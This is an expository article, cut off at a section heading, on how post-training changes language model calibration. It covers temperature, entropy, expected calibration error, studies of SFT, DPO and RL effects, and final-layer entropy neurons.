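# How Post-Training Changes Language Model Calibration: Localised Neurons or Distributed Mechanisms

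## Calibration, entropy and the parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model is right. If a model assigns 80% probability to each of a hundred answers, it is well calibrated if about eighty are correct and overconfident if only sixty are.

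Developers train language models in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example responses, preferences between responses, or problems with checkable answers. Post-training usually makes a model assign higher probability to its outputs, and often makes its probabilities a worse guide to whether those outputs are correct.

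Some units in the last layer regulate confidence, so post-training might change calibration by retuning a few of them. Or the change might be the sum of small shifts across many layers and weights, in which case nobody could reverse it by restoring one small part. Telling these possibilities apart requires some probability, a basic outline of the network's parts, and careful use of the word "localised".

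### Logits, entropy and temperature

The last step of the network produces one score per token, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A hypothetical model with a vocabulary of only four tokens assigns them logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 after the text "The capital of Australia is". The column for T = 1 shows the ordinary softmax probabilities.

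| Token | Logit | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.455 | 0.644 | 0.865 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.276 | 0.237 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Perth | −1 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.245 | 0.948 | 0.455 |

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the token or answer it outputs, here 0.644 for Canberra. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

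$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With four tokens, it peaks at ln 4, about 1.386, when all are equally likely. Entropy usually falls as the top token's probability rises, but two distributions with the same top probability can have different entropies. A model with 0.6 on its top token has an entropy of 0.67 nats if one other token holds the remaining 0.4, and 3.44 nats if a thousand tokens share it equally.

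The other columns show the effect of temperature, a single number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as a way to correct overconfident classifiers. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution and a T above 1 flattens it. The order of the tokens never changes, so Canberra remains the most probable token in every column and accuracy stays the same.

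Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that cooling always lowers entropy. Writing β for 1/T,

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance is that of the logit of a token drawn from the model's own distribution at that temperature. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy falls as β rises, unless all the logits tie. They also prove that temperature is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top answer (apart from adding a constant to all of them, which softmax cancels). So if post-training changed confidence and left every ranking alone, and did so linearly, it would have to look like a change of temperature.

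All this holds for one token at a time. Over a sequence, lowering the temperature at each step separately can raise the total entropy, as Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token toy model. In their model, a lower temperature favours the first token after which the second is almost a coin toss, so over some range of temperatures the entropy of the pair goes up. This is a good reason to be wary of inferring how varied a model's whole answers are from claims about next-token entropy.

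### Calibration and its error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p is correct, for every p. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

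where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the number of predictions, and acc and conf are the share correct and the average confidence within the bin.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 four-option questions, and its leftover probability is always split evenly among the three options it doesn't choose. We then halve its temperature.

| Bin | Questions | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap after |
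|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 25 | 7 (28%) | 0.28 | 0.312 | 0.032 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 25 | 10 (40%) | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.171 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.80 | 0.980 | 0.180 |

The ECE rises from 0 to 0.25 × 0.032 + 0.25 × 0.171 + 0.5 × 0.180, or about 0.14, even though every answer is the same as before and accuracy is still 57%. If the model had started out underconfident, the same sharpening could have improved its calibration, so low entropy is a fault only when confidence exceeds accuracy.

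ECE does not measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that put 57% on each of 100 answers and got 57 right would have a perfect ECE of zero, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

Real networks can be as miscalibrated as the toy example. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer image network, and fitting a single temperature cut it to 1.26%. Giving each class its own multiplier did no better (1.32%), because the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". An error that one number can fix need not have its cause in one place, because ten thousand tiny weight changes that each stretch the logits a little would leave an error that a single temperature corrects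 just as well.

Any claim about a language model's calibration must also specify which probabilities it concerns. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are right. The two are close in multiple-choice tests because the answer is a single letter, which is partly why Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) chose that format in *Calibration Across Layers*. Stated confidence, which is what a model outputs in words or numbers when a user asks how sure it is, differs from both.

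### The path of a prediction

At every token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still like for its size, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds to it in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, never from later ones. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write its output as

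$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

where x is the residual stream after a normalisation step, the matrices W and vectors b hold learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector in the middle. It has an activation, which varies with the text, and a column of output weights, which does not. What the neuron adds to the stream is the activation times that column.

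After the last layer comes the final normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, without the subtraction and the shift.) The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2, then produces the logits:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

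Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting embedding and the outputs of every head and neuron. Post-training could shift the logits by changing any of these terms, or by changing many of them slightly, which makes a distributed explanation plausible from the start.

A component can also change confidence more directly through the normalisation step, which divides the whole vector by the spread of its entries. If the component makes the vector larger in a direction that hardly affects the logits, normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector. The logits then shrink together, which has much the same effect as raising the temperature. Some last-layer neurons regulate confidence this way, which makes a localised explanation plausible too.

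### What post-training optimises

Pre-training minimises the log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guo and colleagues note that this loss is lowest in expectation when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Pre-training therefore directly pushes a base model towards calibration, at least on text like its training data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally keeps that loss but changes the data. The model learns to predict example responses to instructions, so the target changes from text in general to what the annotators or stronger models that wrote the examples would have said.

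Preference training uses comparisons. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rank answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm called PPO updates the language model to score higher. Direct preference optimisation, DPO, does without the second network. It takes a prompt q with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimises

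$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y^+|q)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|q)} - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y^-|q)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-|q)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, π is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It has no term for whether either response is true, or for how often responses of that kind are true.

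In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, the model attempts problems, typically in mathematics or code, and a program scores the attempts. A common algorithm is GRPO, which generates several answers to the same problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, explains that GRPO is appealing because it doesn't need the separate critic network that standard PPO uses.

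A reward for correct answers, unlike log loss, favours putting all the probability on the likeliest answer. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance that answer A is right and a 40% chance that B is, and let p be the model's probability of A. The expected log loss, −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.6. With one point for a correct answer, the expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which keeps rising until p = 1. Training stops short of that extreme, and many recipes penalise drift from the starting model, but the reward itself does nothing to keep p at 0.6.

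To separate the effects of each post-training stage, researchers need the intermediate checkpoints, but most developers publish only the final one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all of theirs for the Allen Institute for AI's models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The "Think" models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. A separate line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion base model, so researchers can see the effect of the rewards without the imitation training that normally comes first. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion Think model was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces in SFT and about 200,000 preference pairs in DPO. Recipes keep changing, and *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026)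 studies a further stage, on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher judges a model's outputs and the model learns from those judgements.

### Three meanings of "localised"

Calling a change in calibration localised can mean that the weights changed in one place. Researchers can test this by subtracting the base model's weights from the post-trained model's, or by swapping blocks of layers between the two. Subtraction alone can mislead, because the size of a weight change may not match its effect.

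A claim of localisation may instead be causal, meaning that post-training affects confidence through activations in one part of the model. Researchers test this by intervening on activations. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a fixed or average value, while patching copies an activation from one run or model into another. If copying a few activations from the post-trained model into the base model reproduces most of the difference in confidence, the effect passes through those activations.

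The weakest claim is that researchers can read confidence from the activations at some place in the network. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the activations at one layer and position. Joshi and colleagues instead apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there.

Whether post-training changes calibration through localised or distributed mechanisms is mainly a causal question. A change is localised if a small set of neurons can produce or undo its effect on confidence. It is distributed if the effect is the sum of small contributions from many neurons, layers or weights. Weights and probes provide only indirect evidence about this, and a case from late 2026 shows that causal, weight and probe evidence can differ widely.

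Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He scored the answers by sensitivity, d′, which is zero at chance and negative when the evidence points the wrong way. On textbook summaries, SFT lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 7B and from +0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5 8B. He joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and found that the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. To find the causal path, he patched the residual stream from one checkpoint into the other. From mid-depth on, patching transferred the change at the positions of the question and answer cue, which follow the text, but not at the positions of the text itself. At shallower depths, the text positions also contributed in one of the two models. Probes at two thirds of the network's depth separated the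 human texts from the AI texts almost perfectly, with a median d′ of 3.70 out of a maximum of 3.73 for that number of texts. On another set, of short chat messages, a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, did about as well as the deep probes.

The weight evidence points to the early layers, the causal path from mid-depth runs through the question, and the information is readable nearly everywhere, including places where the answers don't use it. Laubrock measured how well a judgement separates two classes, not whether its probabilities are calibrated, and his probes read authorship rather than confidence. His results therefore show that these three locations can differ under post-training, but not that they do for confidence.

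In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, located each by patching, and then rewrote each by editing the weights of a single layer. The patching results barely predicted where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the patching results raised that to 94.8%. Average edit scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the layer has a special role. In work on confidence, Stolfo and colleagues found that disabling one attention head in the middle of GPT-2 Small made a confidence-regulating neuron in the last layer much less active on repeated text. Training that altered only the head could therefore act through a neuron whose own weights had not changed.

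*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing features that a truth probe relied on in Gemma 2 9B. Removing 16 features that also strongly influenced the model's output flipped its true-or-false answer in 13% of cases, and removing larger sets flipped up to 27%. Removing equal-sized sets of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between what probes can read and what affects the output for confidence in Gemma 3 27B. Probes could read the model's stated confidence at many positions in the prompt. Altering the activations at the line break just after the answer changed the confidence the model then stated. The same interventions one token later had no effect, although the probes could still read the signal there.

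## How post-training changes a model's output probabilities

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is a standard citation for the claim that post-training harms calibration. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was close to its accuracy before post-training, but not after. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is one of the later attempts to restore calibration.

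Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already seen the same problem in a model trained on human preferences. They largely fixed its calibration on several independent tasks by dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 in every evaluation. With two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could undo.

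A single temperature may not fix the calibration of every post-trained model, because most answers are longer than one multiple-choice letter and post-training now has several stages. If it did, a few neurons that act like a temperature would be a plausible cause of the change in calibration.

### Confidence in whole answers

A model that knows the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that confidence by sampling. For each question, the researchers drew 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 70%, and the model is marked correct if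 Paris is the right answer. They grouped maths answers by matching strings, and most other answers by having another language model judge which were equivalent.

The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Worked examples in the prompt steered each model towards a one-word answer, a full sentence or, for maths only, step-by-step reasoning.

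Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many of the post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. On competition-level maths, the base version of Qwen3 14B had a smoothed ECE of 0.030 and 0.024 in the two short styles, compared with 0.951 and 0.504 for the post-trained version.

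A calibration error of 0.951 means the model was nearly always certain and nearly always wrong. This is partly a problem of accuracy, because a model that can't solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning can be calibrated only if its 50 samples are spread over many answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the post-trained model's error fell to 0.154.

Reasoning instead raised the base model's error to 0.202, and the model was underconfident when it reasoned. On easier school maths, when base models reasoned step by step, their most common answer was usually right, but its share of the samples was smaller than the models' accuracy. The post-trained models were also underconfident on school maths when they reasoned, but they were overconfident on the competition problems. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on the task and on how the model answers, though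 post-training generally made models overconfident when they gave short answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' good calibration to the log loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from every wording of its most likely answer on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Pre-training should find such an adjustment if it is easy to learn, and it should be easy to learn if the network can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

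This last step is a conjecture, which they tested by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of answers before it had written anything. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The failures were mostly in step-by-step reasoning, where the answer depends on working that the model has not yet done. The argument assumes training with log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out.

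### Supervised fine-tuning and reward optimisation

Under this theory, SFT should harm calibration less than training on preferences or rewards, because SFT keeps the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on one model family: the base Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration. The ICLR 2026 abstract uses the broader phrase "instruction-tuning procedures", which is safer because most of the post-trained models in the study had gone through several kinds of training.

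Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured calibration after each post-training stage in another model family, the Allen Institute's post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the ECE was 14.9% after SFT, rose to 25.1% after DPO, and barely changed after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, at 25.2%. The base version of the closely related Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 9.5% on MedMCQA, so SFT probably worsened calibration too.

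In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other permitted labels. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

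| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT clearly gave the best results. The abstract's statement that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is hard to reconcile with the table, where both lowered the ECE and only DPO lowered the AUROC. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without lowering the model's confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT can correct overconfidence, but it doesn't show that reward training harms the calibration of a well-calibrated model.

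The SFT data also matter. They closely resembled the test because they covered the same seven benchmarks, including the questions about whether an answer was correct. General instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate good responses on many subjects, without tying its probabilities to accuracy on medical exams. This difference would explain how SFT could cut the ECE to 0.034 in one experiment and probably raise it in another.

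Xie, Liu and Yao also report that the original model's confidence was usually extreme. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 54% correctly. Its confidence was below 0.1 on 25% of the questions and above 0.9 on about 69%. It was between those values on under 6% of the questions before SFT and about 82% after.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar split on decision tasks. GRPO produced models about 3% more accurate than SFT did, but hardly changed the distribution of confidence, which was already concentrated near 1. Here too, the starting model was overconfident.

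*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding whole responses for being correct is enough by itself to make a model overconfident. Because such rewards favour certainty, they push the logits far apart on the training problems. Logits vary continuously with the input, so the wide gaps carry over to similar problems. If overconfidence spreads this way, it should be worst close to the training problems, and a single temperature would describe it poorly.

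### One temperature for every input

Post-training can't be just a change of temperature, because it changes the model's most likely answer to some questions, which a temperature change can't do. It is still an open question whether a single temperature change could explain the rise in confidence on questions where the answer stays the same.

Luo and colleagues came close to testing this. Ordinary temperature scaling needs labelled questions because it picks the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest likelihood. Luo and colleagues avoided labels by choosing the temperature that brought the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. When they fitted the temperature on all the questions, the post-trained model became underconfident.

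The cause was the questions on which the two models disagreed. Suppose there are two options, the post-trained model prefers A, and the base model gives A only 40%. Any finite temperature leaves the post-trained model above 50% on A, so getting as close as possible to the base model takes an infinite temperature, which gives an even split. Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but with three or more it also depends on how the base model spreads the rest of its probability. Post-training also tends to improve accuracy, so the base model's confidence understates how often the post-trained model's answers are right.

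To address this, they fitted the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, this cut the ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for temperature scaling with labels. On MedMCQA, the ECE of DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat fell from 26.6% to 1.7%, and all three stages of the Llama 3.1 family finished between 4.6% and 6.0%.

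Within one dataset, then, a single number removes most of the average error. That is decent evidence for something temperature-like, with some important gaps:

- On MMLU they fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so the result doesn't show that one would serve for all 57.
- A low ECE can hide errors on individual questions, since overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out.
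- The method also worked on GPT-4o with base models from other developers, cutting its ECE from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. A borrowed base model can reveal how hard the questions are, but it can't reveal what post-training did to GPT-4o.

Xie, Chen and colleagues argued the opposite, that different tokens need different corrections. Most tokens in a response are ordinary connecting words, so the few that carry the facts hardly affect a temperature fitted to the whole text. Their method, adaptive temperature scaling, adds a network layer that reads the model's last hidden state and outputs a temperature for each token. They trained it on general instruction data and tested it on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each cell gives the ECE with no scaling, with one temperature, and with a temperature per token.

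| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

For Llama 2 13B Chat, a single temperature worked nearly as well as adaptive temperatures on TriviaQA, but the same single temperature barely helped on TruthfulQA. This is weaker evidence against a uniform change than it seems, because the two methods were trained with different losses. The single temperature minimised ordinary log loss, while the adaptive version used a loss that pushes the model towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary wherever its top token is wrong. Xie, Chen and colleagues also trained the adaptive version of Llama 2 7B Chat with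 the ordinary loss. On MMLU, moving from one temperature to many reduced ECE from 0.270 to 0.226, and changing the loss reduced it further to 0.125, so more than two thirds of the improvement came from the loss.

Internet text is full of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be miscalibrated on this benchmark. If a post-trained model's calibration error varies from task to task, the base model's error may have varied too. To learn what post-training changed, researchers have to compare the two models question by question, rather than compare only one model with the correct answers.

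A learned correction's failure to beat a single temperature is also weak evidence that every token needs the same correction. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) studies a different problem, making a small fast model's probabilities match those of a larger one. Its learned per-token temperatures did no better than a global one, and sometimes slightly worse. But choosing the best temperature for each token with hindsight gave a larger gain than global scaling, so the best temperature did vary between tokens, and the add-on network had not learned to predict it.

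A more direct test would take the questions on which the base and post-trained models agree, compute for each question the temperature that maps one model's confidence onto the other's, and measure how much this temperature varies. When a question has two options, the temperature is the ratio of the two models' log-odds. If post-training acted as a single temperature, this ratio would be the same for every question.

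### Narrower generation and the text already written

When a model writes at length, post-training shows up as a loss of variety. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here H is the entropy of the whole response to a prompt x, and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. They estimated the branching factor from 50 responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1. At each step, they kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

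Post-training typically made the branching factor two to five times lower in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The difference was largest at the start of the response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a model's own text with random tokens and had the model continue from there. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model generated more text. Conditioning on its own output evidently makes a model's next-token predictions more confident, with or without post-training. Post-training changes the level of the branching factor and how steeply it falls early on.

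Less varied output doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. On a story-writing task, SFT cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. For the 13B model, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another developer's pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. SFT therefore often narrows generation the most, although DPO harmed calibration more in both model families where researchers compared the two. Stories have no correct answer, so if a model has learned to write one kind of story, its probabilities may accurately reflect a narrower set of training examples.

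The comparison with temperature is also imperfect here. Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B and its instruction-tuned version on science questions at a temperature of 0.6. The two models had almost the same branching factor (1.31 and 1.28) and accuracy (78.0% and 78.5%). But when they repeatedly resampled single answers, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 27.8 points for the base model and 16.4 for the instruction-tuned one. The branching factor averages over many easy tokens in a long response, so the few tokens that determine the answer barely affect it.

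Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training narrows the distribution mostly by steering the model towards typical assistant wording, such as an opening "Sure", after which the base model would be nearly as predictable as the post-trained one. They tested this with "nudging", a technique from earlier work. The base Llama 3 70B wrote most of each response, but wherever its top token had low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor dropped. Because the base model's weights stayed the same, the drop must have come from the preceding text.

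The experiment is suggestive, but it can't show how much of the usual narrowing arises this way. The small model inserted words exactly where the base model was unsure, so the procedure removed the most open choices as well as changing the style. A useful control would insert the base model's own top word at the same points. If that lowered the branching factor just as much, the effect would not be specific to assistant wording.

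Still, nudging exposes an ambiguity in any comparison where each model writes its own response. Let H(M, W) be the average next-token entropy of model M as it reads responses written by model W. The measured difference then splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{base},\text{base}) - H(\text{post},\text{post}) = \bigl[H(\text{base},\text{base}) - H(\text{base},\text{post})\bigr] + \bigl[H(\text{base},\text{post}) - H(\text{post},\text{post})\bigr]$$

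The first bracket measures how much more confident the base model becomes when it processes the post-trained model's responses instead of its own. The second measures the effect of the changed network on identical text. A small change to the first few tokens could make the first bracket large, because every later token depends on them. Comparing neurons while each model generates its own text would combine both effects, and researchers might mistake a reaction to different text for a change in how the network regulates confidence.

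Text already in the response can't explain everything, though. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the model's first token is its answer, so there is no earlier response text to make it overconfident. The fall from 12 to 1.2 also occurs at the start of a response. But Yang and colleagues gave the post-trained models their official chat templates, which use fixed markers to separate the user's message from the reply, so the two kinds of model received slightly different inputs even at the first token.

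## How final-layer neurons raise and lower confidence

If post-training sharpens predictions roughly as a lower temperature would, some part of the network must be able to act like a temperature, and a few neurons in the last layer can. Katz and Belinkov (2023) first described these neurons in *VISIT*, using a tool they had built to draw the computation inside GPT-2 as a graph. They found that the neurons were active on every input and called them regularisation neurons, but did not link them to confidence.

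Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, came across the same kind of neuron while comparing copies of GPT-2 trained from different random initial weights. They ranked neurons by the norm, or length, of their output weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that still has them at the end is probably useful. Yet the neuron with the 15th largest norm in one copy of GPT-2 Medium had less effect on the relative sizes of the logits than any other neuron in the model. It was in the last layer, where a neuron can influence only the final prediction, so its large weights apparently had almost no effect.

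Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron acted through the final normalisation. They fixed its activation at a series of values and, for comparison, did the same with 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. As the neuron's activation increased, the normalisation's divisor grew sharply and entropy rose, while the correct token kept roughly the same rank. They called this neuron an entropy neuron.

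### From large weights to small logits

An entropy neuron has output weights with a large norm and a low LogitVar, a measure of how unevenly the neuron pushes on the logits:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{out}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)}\cdot w_{out}}{\|w_U^{(t)}\|\,\|w_{out}\|}\right)$$

Here $w_{out}$ is the neuron's vector of output weights, $w_U^{(t)}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that raised the logit for "Paris" and lowered the others would have a high LogitVar. A neuron that raised every logit equally would have almost no LogitVar, and softmax would cancel its effect. Because the formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, LogitVar depends on the direction of the output weights but not their size, so a neuron can have a large norm and a small LogitVar.

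To find where such neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector in that direction. In GPT-2 Small, the values drop almost to zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. They call the last dozen or so directions an effective null space, because a vector can be long in these directions and hardly change the logits.

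They measured how much of a neuron's output lies there by

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{T} w_{out}\|}{\|w_{out}\|}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the null-space directions. A random vector in GPT-2 Small would have a ρ of about 0.125 for a null space of 12 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space.

The null space is surprising because the matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257, so it has enough room to use every direction. Stolfo and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The matrix in the version with dropout had lower singular values, most clearly among the smallest ten or so.

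The effect on confidence comes from the normalisation. Suppose the final residual vector has a part of length a that affects the logits and a part of length b in the null space. Normalisation divides both by something proportional to the total length, so the logits scale with

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

Suppose a vector has norm 10 and no component in the null space, and the logits of two candidate tokens differ by 3. An entropy neuron adds a null-space component of length 10, at right angles to the vector, which raises the norm to 14.1. The logits are multiplied by 0.71, so their difference falls to 2.12.

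| Length in the null space | Total norm | Logit difference | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

A temperature of 1.41 would produce exactly the second row. But a neuron's activation changes from token to token, so an entropy neuron sets a different temperature at each position, much like the adaptive temperature scaling that Xie, Chen and colleagues added from outside the model.

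The same neuron can also raise confidence. If the vector already has a component of −10 in the null space, adding 10 cancels it, the norm falls from 14.1 to 10, and the prediction gets sharper. This might explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised an entropy neuron's activation. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886) and generally lowers entropy. They suggested that the model may have one or more "global uncertainty directions" that several neurons adjust.

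Entropy neurons can flatten a prediction without limit by adding length in the null space, but they can sharpen it only until there is no null-space length left to remove. Post-training mostly makes models more confident, so to do this through entropy neurons it would have to remove length. Kadavath and colleagues needed a temperature of 2.5 to correct their preference-trained model. If entropy neurons alone caused that much sharpening and the rest of the vector stayed the same, the null space would have to hold at least 84% of the base model's squared norm, since 1 − 1/2.5² = 0.84. Anyone with the weights can measure this share, which limits how much entropy neurons could contribute.

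### Separating the normalisation effect from the direct one

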